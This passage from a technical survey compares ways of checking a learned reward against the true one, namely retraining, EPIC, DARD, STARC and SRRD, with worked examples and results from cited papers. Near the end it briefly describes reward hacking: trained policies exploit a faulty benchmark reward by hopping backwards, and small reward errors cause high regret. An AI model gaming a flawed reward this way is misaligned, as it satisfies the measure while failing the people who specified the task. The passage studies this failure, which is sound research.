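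Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) retrain language models on a reconstructed reward in *IR³*. They collect responses to the same prompts from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give responses that score highly on a reward learned from human preferences. They then train a network to pick out the RLHF model's response from among several by the earlier version, and use the network's scores as the reconstructed reward. Policies trained on this reward had win rates within 2% of 50% against the original RLHF models.

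This shows that retraining can work far beyond simulated robots, but the test is less demanding than it sounds. In theory, the reconstructed reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the later and earlier models' probabilities of giving a response, plus a constant for each prompt. Like the log-probability reward for ordinary IRL, this reward reproduces the observed behaviour by construction if the conditions stay the same. A win rate near 50% is therefore good evidence that the network captured the change in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it found the reward that produced it. The correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward is more direct evidence that it found that reward.

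### Telling a bad reward from failed training

Gleave and colleagues object that a poor retraining score may reflect failed training instead of a bad reward. This distinction matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know what the expert was pursuing, but less to an engineer who only wants to train new policies, since a reward that no available algorithm can optimise is of little use to the engineer.

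Several controls can separate the two explanations. The simplest is to train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice. In PointMaze this policy earned −5.19, so AIRL's −27.3 can't be explained by the algorithm being unable to solve the maze. LFIRL's 31% in the large maze is harder to interpret without such a score. Its reward correlated with the true reward about as well in the large maze (0.84) as in the small one (0.83), which suggests that the large maze may be harder for SAC.

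Training on the true reward isn't a perfect control, because a learned reward can be easier or harder to optimise than the true one. After the wall moved in PointMaze, policies trained on the preference-based reward earned −5.04, better than the −6.59 earned by policies trained on the true reward. A further check is to score both the retrained policy and the demonstrations by the *learned* reward. If the demonstrations earn more, the algorithm failed to find the best behaviour under the learned reward, though the reward could also be wrong. If the retrained policy earns more under the learned reward but much less under the true one, the algorithm optimised the learned reward successfully and the problem is the reward itself.

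McKinney and colleagues calculated the new policies in their two-room gridworld instead of training them, so the failures there came from the rewards. In larger worlds, the reward shaping used in EvIL can help separate the two causes. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so if it raises the final return, at least part of the original shortfall came from the difficulty of learning. By this test, some of the gap between IRL++ and the expert came from training.

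Retraining can also make a reward look better than it is, so a retraining study should include a constant reward as a control too. It should also include at least one changed environment, because the expert's log-probabilities can be mistaken for a reward in the original one.

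## Measuring the learned reward against the true one by correlation and EPIC

Retraining takes a lot of simulation and doesn't always show whether a poor result comes from a bad reward or failed training. In a constructed test, the experimenter has both the learned and the true reward and can compare them directly without training a policy. But rescaling and potential shaping can make equivalent rewards look unrelated. Measures of agreement differ mainly in how many of these harmless differences they remove.

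### Comparing the weights of linear rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the simplest check is to compare the learned weights with the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review the measures that researchers in human-robot interaction use for this. One is *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned weight vector w′ and the true one w:

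alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

The cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so it ignores positive rescaling. Another measure is the mean squared difference between the weights, which is sensitive to their scale.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a robot that moves at constant speed and can't turn too sharply to illustrate the problem. The reward's two features are path length and jerkiness, both counted as negative. The table shows the true reward of the path the robot plans with each set of weights.

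| Weights | Alignment | Reward, first destination | Reward, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

A and B have the same alignment and squared error, but their losses differ. On the way to the first destination, A loses 0.08 and B loses 0.52. On the way to the second, A loses 0.17 and B loses nothing. The loss depends on how the planner responds to the weights. The best path may stay the same over a wide range of weights and then jump to the other side of an obstacle.

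They also prove that the lost reward can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1. Suppose one path scores 10 higher than another on the first feature and 14 lower on the second. Under estimate B, the first path scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 14 = 0.4 higher, but under the true weights it scores 2 lower. If both differences were 100 times larger, the loss would be 200 and the alignment would still be 0.98. This result holds only if the features can grow without limit. Otherwise, the loss is at most the distance between the two weight vectors times the distance between the two paths' feature totals.

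Their simulations are better evidence about ordinary cases. For each of three robot tasks, they drew sets of 100 random weight vectors and treated each vector as an estimate of a simulated user's weights. Alignment's correlation with the share of the best possible reward that the robot earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 across users and situations. Random estimates may not resemble the output of a real learning method, but these results give little reason to trust alignment on its own.

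Alignment also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the commuter's true reward is −1 per minute and −1 per pound of toll, and a method learns weights of −1 and −2. The alignment is 0.95. If the designer had measured time in hours, the same two rewards would have weights of (−60, −1) and (−60, −2), and the alignment would be 0.9999.

### Correlating the returns of whole episodes

The individual weights of a neural network have no such meaning, so experimenters compare the rewards it outputs with the true ones. They often total the learned and true rewards in each of a set of episodes, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists of totals. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 for IQ-Learn on Hopper with ten demonstrations. They obtained 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for steps in the demonstrations and 0 for the agent's own steps.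 IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong.

GAIL's 0.90 is surprisingly high for a method whose discriminator should end up giving the same output everywhere. Episode length may explain some of it. Suppose four Hopper episodes last 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 steps and have true returns of 250, 1,400, 2,100 and 3,500. A constant reward of 1 per step gives returns equal to the episode lengths, and these have a correlation of 0.99 with the true returns. IQ-Learn's 0.99 on Hopper therefore doesn't show that its reward is much better than a constant, though it may well be. The 0.86 on HalfCheetah is more informative because all HalfCheetah episodes have the same length.

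The choice of episodes affects the correlation even when they all have the same length. In the earlier example with three routes, the first learned reward had a correlation of 0.93 with the true one over all three routes, but −1 over routes A and B alone. Mixing very bad episodes with very good ones usually produces a high correlation, because almost any sensible reward separates them. Near the end of training, a policy has to choose between good and slightly better behaviour, and the overall correlation may reveal little about whether the learned reward ranks those correctly.

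IQ-Learn's formula gives another reason for caution. Its reward is Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and its policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), at least when the actions form a finite list. Its reward is therefore

log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′),

which is the log-probability reward for its own policy with a shaping term added. Such a reward can track the true return in the original simulator because good episodes contain expert-like actions. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer.

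Shaping can also distort the correlation when episodes start in different places. Suppose half the commuter's trips start from home and half from a hotel. A potential of 1,000 at home and 0 at the hotel subtracts 1,000 from the return of every trip from home. If we shape two unrelated rewards this way, their returns will be almost perfectly correlated. If we use opposite potentials for the two rewards, the correlation will be close to −1. Gleave and colleagues call this measure episode return correlation (ERC) and use it as a baseline. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, they got a correlation of only about 0.37 between a reward and a shaped version of itself.

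Comparing ranks instead of totals doesn't solve these problems. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards with TAC, a score that measures how closely two rewards agree on the ranking of trajectories. It uses TAC because training policies in its environments would take too many resources, and it argues that the score is strong if the trajectories are numerous and diverse. That condition is important because a constant reward would rank the four Hopper episodes perfectly.

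### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues introduced the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance in 2020 to compare rewards one transition at a time. They believed it was the first quantitative method for evaluating a reward function without training a policy. EPIC converts each reward to a canonical form to remove shaping, then correlates the results over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences in scale.

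To get the canonical form, first choose a distribution over states and another over actions. For each state s, let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action from s and arriving in a random state. Let M be the average of m(s) over random states. The canonical reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

This is just the original reward shaped by the potential m, minus a constant. Shaping R with some other potential Φ doesn't change C. If the average potential is P, the shaping adds γP − Φ(s) to m(s) and γP − P to M. The last three terms of the formula therefore change by

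γ(γP − Φ(s′)) − (γP − Φ(s)) − γ(γP − P) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′),

which exactly cancels the γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to R.

A world with two states and one action is small enough to check by hand. In this example, γ is 0.5, all the distributions are uniform, and the reward is 1 for arriving in state 2. We then shape this reward with a potential of 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
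|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For the shaped reward, the average reward for leaving state 1 is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, the average for leaving state 2 is (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The canonical reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 is then 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. For the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the canonical reward for the same transition is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

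The next part turns the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards into a *Pearson distance*:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 when ρ is −1. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change the distance. In the example, the raw rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and a Pearson distance of 0.45, even though they are equivalent. Their canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

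The correlation also needs a *coverage distribution*, which specifies which transitions to compare and how to weight them. The example gives the four transitions equal weight. In a large environment, the experimenter might collect transitions from a random policy and estimate the averages in the canonical form from a separate sample. With 4,096 transitions in each sample, Gleave and colleagues took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons between rewards for their line task. They estimate that training policies on the rewards instead, with three runs each, would have taken more than four hours.

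EPIC is simpler to calculate when both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) show in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* that the canonical form then only subtracts a constant from each reward, so EPIC is the Pearson distance between the raw rewards.

EPIC is unaffected by shaping and positive rescaling, but it changes when reward is redistributed among possible next states. Such redistribution is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same, so EPIC is stricter than a retraining test in the original environment and more suitable for someone who wants to use the reward in other environments.

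### Rewards that differ only on slippery ground

Gleave and colleagues show this strictness with two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, for a 3 × 3 gridworld. When every move goes as intended, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which runs along the middle row, so the expected value difference (EVD) would be 0 whichever reward is treated as the true one. But Cliff includes a penalty of −4 for falling off the edge, so if the agent is likely to slip, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row, accepting a penalty of −1 to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27.

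An EPIC distance of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, but it doesn't show whether the difference between the two rewards matters in a given environment. The distance is the same on firm ground, where the difference doesn't change the best policy, and on slippery ground, where it could lead to a much worse one.

The hand-written rewards also include one called Sparse and a rescaled, shaped version of it called Dense. They look quite different when plotted, but their EPIC distance is 0. Another baseline, NPEC, searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that is closest to the other. In large environments, this search is slow and often stops too early. NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards in the line task, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

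EPIC is sometimes less discriminating than ERC. Gleave and colleagues compared running rewards with backflip rewards on Hopper. EPIC gave every such pair a distance of about 0.71, as if the two rewards were unrelated. ERC gave lower distances to pairs that favoured movement in the same direction, which seems a useful distinction. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ERC may sometimes be attractive but warn against relying on it alone.

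### PointMaze and the choice of coverage

The more relevant test for IRL uses the rewards learned in PointMaze. Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true one under three coverage distributions: transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two during an episode.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
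| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column. The distances also separate the rewards that trained good new policies from those that did not, both in the original maze and after the wall moved. ERC was less stable. With random coverage, its distance for state-only AIRL was 22 times its distance for preference comparisons, but with expert coverage only about 1.5 times.

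This is encouraging evidence for EPIC, but it comes from four learned rewards in one maze, and the gap between the good and bad rewards was very large. EPIC did not predict the smaller differences. The reward learned from preference comparisons had about twice the EPIC distance of the one learned by regression, yet new policies trained on it did better after the wall moved.

Mirage, the hand-built reward with a falsely high value at one distant spot, shows how EPIC can fail. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert policy gains nothing by going there. When the coverage data comes from either policy alone, EPIC therefore rates Mirage as closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, although new policies trained on Mirage fail badly. A mixture of the two policies sometimes follows the expert around the wall and then moves at random, so it visits the spot often enough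 to raise Mirage's distance to 0.397.

An experimenter who didn't know about the spot could easily have chosen one of the other distributions. In a large environment, a random policy may cover very little of what a trained policy will eventually do, even though it seems like a neutral choice. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including retraining, gives information only about the transitions it visits. But retraining has an advantage, because it steers the new policy toward transitions where the learned reward is high.

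The choice of coverage distribution can also make a good reward appear far from the true one. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance for regression rose to 0.705, higher than the 0.558 for AIRL with states and actions. When they generated states and next states independently, so that most transitions were physically impossible, the distance for regression rose to 0.398. The regression model had never been trained on such transitions, and errors on them would not affect a real agent. EPIC's canonical form has a similar weakness because it averages over moves between unrelated states. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later distance called DARD takes the dynamics into account when removing shaping.

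### What the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from using the learned reward. In a finite world, the best policy for the learned reward has a regret under the true reward R of at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution.

K describes how well the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter. For the best policy under each of the two rewards, K times a transition's share of the coverage must be at least the probability that the policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the commuter's best route always starts with the ring road, and this transition makes up 1% of the coverage, K must be at least 100. If the coverage leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no K is large enough and the bound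 doesn't apply, so Mirage's tiny distance under expert coverage doesn't contradict the theorem.

The number 16 is the product of factors from three steps in the proof. Going from the EPIC distance to the average absolute difference between the standardised rewards gives a factor of 2. Allowing for errors in the returns of both policies gives another factor of 2, and converting from the canonical form back to the original reward gives a factor of 4.

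A bound is useful only if it is lower than the largest regret that could occur anyway. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, every return lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so regret can never exceed 2R_max/(1 − γ). When ‖R‖₂ is close to R_max, the EPIC bound is an improvement only if 16KD is less than 2, or

D < 1/(8K).

K can't be less than 1, so in this case a distance of 0.125 or more guarantees nothing. In practice K is usually much larger. For the town with 100 junctions and four roads out of each, uniform coverage of every combination of junction, road and next junction allows K to be as high as 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. The distance would then have to be below about 0.000003. Covering only the 400 transitions that are possible when each road leads to one place reduces K to at most 400, but this still requires a distance below about 0.0003. The best learned reward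 in PointMaze had a distance of 0.026. (PointMaze has continuous states, so it needs a different version of the bound, which assumes smooth rewards and adds a term for the mismatch in coverage.)

The requirement is less strict when rewards are rare. If 1% of the covered transitions have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, ‖R‖₂ is only 0.1. But the bound would still be far too loose for most of the distances people report. It is mainly useful as a qualitative guarantee that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does. The guarantee also applies to environments with different dynamics if the coverage includes the transitions that the best policies would make there.

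The theorem does not hold in reverse, since a large EPIC distance need not mean high regret. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so every policy has the same return. *STARC* (2023) also objects that the bound covers only the regret of policies that are exactly optimal for each reward, which is not the regret that usually matters in practice.

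### EPIC distances in practice

EPIC takes little enough compute to use as a first check. Rocamonde and colleagues used it to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They wanted a simulated humanoid to kneel. This task has no true reward function, so they instead used a person's labels of a set of states as kneeling or not kneeling. The EPIC distance fell smoothly as the CLIP models got larger, but the success rate of the trained policies was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest. EPIC identified the best reward, but the distances could not have shown which rewards would be good enough to train on.

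*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the results. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence of this.

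The same paper illustrates that a benchmark's reward may itself be faulty, which limits the usefulness of any distance from it. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. On the walking and crawling tasks, scripted policies earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. A learned reward could therefore be at a distance of 0 from the benchmark's reward and still encourage unwanted behaviour.

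A reward can be useful even if its distance from the true one is large. For example, a reward that guides a robot arm towards a button in small steps can train an excellent policy but have little correlation with the benchmark's reward. Its EPIC distance would be close to 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. This is less of a problem for a scientist who wants to recover the true reward than for an engineer who wants a working policy.

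## Later reward distances and how well they predict behaviour

EPIC's averages include many impossible moves, which is a problem for learned rewards because a network's outputs for moves it never saw in training are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The network could not learn a sensible reward for this from experience, but EPIC still uses its output.

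### Comparing rewards on moves that can happen

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces EPIC's random destinations with places the agent could reach. For a move from s to s′, let S′ be the state reached by a random action A from s, and let S″ be the state reached by a random action from s′. The transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

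where E averages over the random actions and their outcomes. Shaping cancels out of this expression, as it does in EPIC. DARD then takes the Pearson distance between two transformed rewards. The outcomes can come from a simulator or from a learned model of the dynamics.

The last term is a compromise because some of the moves it uses, from a neighbour of s to a neighbour of s′, are also impossible. But the two states are close together, so the learned reward is less likely to be wildly wrong.

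Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, then trained new policies on each. The table gives distances computed on transitions from random actions.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
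| Regression, trained on shuffled moves | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression, trained on real moves | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the preference-based reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned by ordinary regression, although policies trained on the preference-based reward earned less than half as much. The gap of 0.017 is only about 1.5 standard errors over five runs, so it is better read as a failure to separate the two rewards than as a reversal of their order. DARD ranked them correctly, with a smaller gap that is nearly five standard errors.

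The second and third rows suggest that impossible moves inflated the EPIC distances. Noise that no policy could encounter was enough to raise the distance to 0.529. Training the regression model on shuffled combinations of states, like the ones EPIC uses, reduced its EPIC distance from 0.182 to 0.027 but barely changed the return.

A DARD distance means little by itself. The distances of a good reward and a bad one differed by 0.014 here. On transitions from an expert, the good regression reward had a distance of 0.184, nearly three times the bad reward's distance on random transitions. DARD can rank rewards measured on the same transitions, but DARD distances from different studies can't be compared.

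The environments also suited DARD. Wulfe and colleagues changed Reacher by adding a reward for reaching the goal and lengthening the time between steps, so that neighbouring moves would have clearly different rewards. DARD needs this because it subtracts the average reward of nearby moves. If the moves available from a state have true rewards of −5.01, −5.00 and −4.99, the subtraction leaves differences of at most 0.01. A learned reward that is off by up to 0.05 is accurate to within about 1%, but its errors can be five times those differences, so the correlation mostly measures noise.

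In PointMaze, DARD gave a reward learned by regression distances of 0.195 on random transitions and 0.480 on expert ones, while EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. Making each time step five times as long reduced DARD's distances to 0.016 and 0.048. EPIC works well in this maze partly because the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. The learned rewards therefore tend to ignore the next state too, so impossible moves do little harm.

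An inaccurate model of the dynamics can also hide a real difference between two rewards. In driving, a learned model may never predict a crash because crashes are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only on crashes could then have a DARD distance of 0, unless the transitions chosen for the comparison include some crashes.

### Distances that bound regret in both directions

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes differences caused by redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose the commuter chooses between the ring road from the earlier example, which jams one day in ten, and a bridge that always takes 10 minutes. Adding −100 when the ring road is clear and +900 when it is jammed leaves the average reward for taking it unchanged. The table shows the result of adding these numbers to the true reward and to its exact opposite.

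| Reward | Ring road, clear | Ring road, jammed | Ring road, average | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5 | −25 | −7 | −10 |
| True, redistributed | −105 | 875 | −7 | −10 |
| Opposite, redistributed | −95 | 925 | 7 | 10 |

The last two rewards lead to opposite choices, but their correlation over the three outcomes is 0.99998 because the same large numbers dominate both. *STARC* uses this kind of construction to prove that two rewards can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0 while the regret is as large as possible. Two equivalent rewards can also look almost opposite if we add the extra numbers to one copy of the true reward and subtract them from another. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that redistribution alone can push the EPIC distance between equivalent rewards arbitrarily close to 1.

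Few learning methods would produce rewards this strange. But when the dynamics are deterministic, redistribution means changing the rewards of impossible moves, and learned rewards are often wrong for those moves. So this objection partly overlaps with the one that motivated DARD.

#### The recipe

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a generalisation of the three-step approach behind EPIC and DARD, with a choice to make at each step:

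1. Canonicalise each reward, so that rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise the result by dividing it by some measure of its size, which removes differences in scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

The most practical canonical form in the paper is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The experimenter picks any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and calculates its state values V under the reward in question. The canonical reward is

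c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is drawn from the environment's dynamics. This is how much better action a is than what π would do on average.

For a commuter who picks each road half the time, V at home is −8.5, so the canonical reward is +1.5 for the ring road and −1.5 for the bridge. The redistributed version gives the same numbers because the calculation uses only the average of −7. Giving home a potential of 10 lowers both rewards and V by 10, which also leaves the canonical reward unchanged. Dividing by 3, the difference between the best and worst returns, gives +0.5 and −0.5. The opposite reward gives −0.5 and +0.5, so STARC correctly places it as far away as possible.

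#### Soundness and completeness

A distance d is *sound* if a small distance guarantees small regret. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's return under rewards R₁ and R₂. Soundness requires a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

This covers any change of policy that doesn't lower expected return under R₂, including one made by an algorithm that stops before reaching the optimum. A distance is *complete* if a large value guarantees that large regret is possible, meaning that there is a constant L > 0 such that some change of this kind loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂) under R₁. A sound distance doesn't place bad rewards close to the true one, and if it is also complete, it doesn't place harmless rewards far away.

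The paper proves that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that EPIC is neither. This doesn't contradict EPIC's regret bound, which scales with the typical size of the true reward instead of the range of returns. The commuter's redistributed reward has values in the hundreds, but the best and worst policies differ by only 3 minutes. Losing all 3 minutes is a small loss relative to the size of the reward, which is EPIC's standard, but a total loss relative to the range of returns, which is STARC's. STARC's standard seems more useful because an experimenter wants to know how much of the achievable return a policy gives up.

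DARD has no proven regret bound and is not complete. In the paper's counterexample, the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every possible move but differ on the impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is above zero because its last term includes impossible moves.

U and L depend on the environment, and the theorems don't show how large U is or how small L is. Any two STARC distances agree up to constant factors, but those factors could be large enough to matter in practice.

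#### Correlation with regret in random worlds

To see which distances track regret best, the researchers generated random worlds with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they also created 16 intermediate rewards for each pair. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they calculated the regret from optimising each reward when the other was the true one, divided it by the range of returns, and averaged the two values. They tried over 200 combinations of canonical form, size measure and distance measure. The table shows how strongly the resulting distances correlated with regret.

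| Canonical form | Euclidean size and distance | Best combination tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL was clearly better with the Euclidean measures that EPIC and DARD normally use. It also beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations. But in the second column, much of its lead disappears once the other forms have suitable measures. The best combination overall doesn't fully remove redistribution, but its distance weights each move by its probability, which gives impossible moves no weight. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from ignoring those moves.

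Among normalised distances based on VAL, the correlation with regret ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. All of these distances are sound and complete, so the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. Even the best leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. The rewards were random tables of numbers, so these results may not apply to the more systematic errors of IRL methods.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. On Reacher, with sampled transitions, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when the correct value is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, where the correct value is 2. The three rewards were ranked correctly, but sampling noise seems to pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

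STARC also ignores redistribution, which is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. Anyone reusing a reward elsewhere should therefore compute the distance with the new environment's dynamics, as the paper suggests. If those dynamics are unknown, EPIC's stricter comparison is more suitable.

### Comparing rewards from a few recorded transitions

EPIC and DARD can also fail when the experimenter has rewards for only a small sample of transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that EPIC's averages require a reward for every combination of states. If most combinations are missing, the averages are wrong and some of the shaping remains.

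They illustrate this with eight states, one action and a reward that is constant apart from random shaping. The canonical reward for a given transition should not depend on the shaping. Its standard deviation over 1,000 random shapings was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), bases its averages on moves that appear in the sample. It starts with three averages like those in EPIC and DARD: one over moves from s′, one over moves from s, and one over all the moves in the sample. These three leave some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. Two of the four combine states that may never occur together in the sample, but they always include some combinations that do.

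Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much shaping remains. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit on their error measure is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. However, the measure divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. Without that division, SRRD and DARD have the same limit, 8M/3, and EPIC's is 4M. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that SRRD is better than DARD.

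The experiments are more convincing. In a 20 × 20 gridworld and a world of bouncing balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled transitions separately for a reward and a shaped copy of it, then measured the distance between the two samples. The correct distance was always 0. Over 200 trials at each sample size, SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD, which generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the sample always covered less than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation.

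Every pair in that experiment was equivalent, so a measure that always output 0 would have scored perfectly. A second experiment also tested whether the measures could tell different rewards apart. The researchers collected behaviour from several agents, assigned rewards to it by hand or with one of three IRL methods, and tried to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar labelled rewards. The experiment covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records. Averaged over the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, accuracy was 67% with a plain correlation, 70% with EPIC, 70% with DARD and 74% with SRRD. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of the 28 and better than DARD in 24. Its advantage was modest but fairly consistent, though identifying the agent behind a reward is a different task from predicting the regret of optimising it.

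Missing transitions are less of a problem in the usual test with a synthetic expert, because the learned reward is a network and the true one is a program, so the experimenter can calculate both for any transition. SRRD is most useful when the rewards exist only as recorded numbers. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to STARC because it needs value functions, which take iterative computation. That's a fair concern in large environments, but VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy for each reward, which is usually much easier than finding the best one.

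### Small errors on the data and large regret

A learned reward can have a low average error on held-out data and still be wrong on rare transitions, because common transitions dominate the average. A new policy may visit those rare transitions often, so checking accuracy on held-out data does not replace these distances.

Suppose that in 1,000 recorded mornings, the commuter took the ring road 999 times, with an average reward of −7, and a ferry once, with a reward of −60. A learned reward matches the true reward for the ring road but gives the ferry 0. Its average error on the data is only 60/1,000, or 0.06 minutes. The best policy under this reward takes the ferry every day, with an average regret of 53 minutes per trip compared with the ring road. If the ferry appeared once in 10,000 mornings, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

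*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, shows more generally that for any error, however small, there are data distributions for which a reward with that error can still lead to high regret. But for a fixed data distribution that covers everything, a low enough error guarantees low regret. In the first set of records, a reward has to overrate the ferry by at least 53 minutes to make it look as good as the ring road, so any average error below 0.053 is safe. The experimenter can't work out this threshold, though, without knowing how rarely the data include the worst options.

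*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a precise version for language models that choose a response to a prompt. If the average reward error on the data is at most ε, a policy's true value can fall below its estimated value by at most ε times a coverage ratio. This ratio is the policy's probability of choosing a response divided by that response's share of the data, taken for the response where it is largest. The bound is tight, because rewards within the permitted error can come arbitrarily close to it. The ferry policy reaches the bound exactly. Its ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the bound is 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 minutes, which equals the difference between the ferry's learned and true rewards.

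The errors don't have to be widespread either. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the researchers added a bonus to the true reward on only three transitions in each of three randomly generated worlds. The best policies for the altered rewards fell to the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The researchers chose the transitions that a poor policy visits most and made the bonus large enough to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few errors usually do.

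An exact STARC distance would detect the error about the ferry, because it compares the rewards for every action in every state, however rare. If the ring road and the ferry are the only options, the learned reward is at the maximum distance from the true one. But an estimate from recorded transitions can miss the error if the recordings leave out the ferry.

### Reward distances in use

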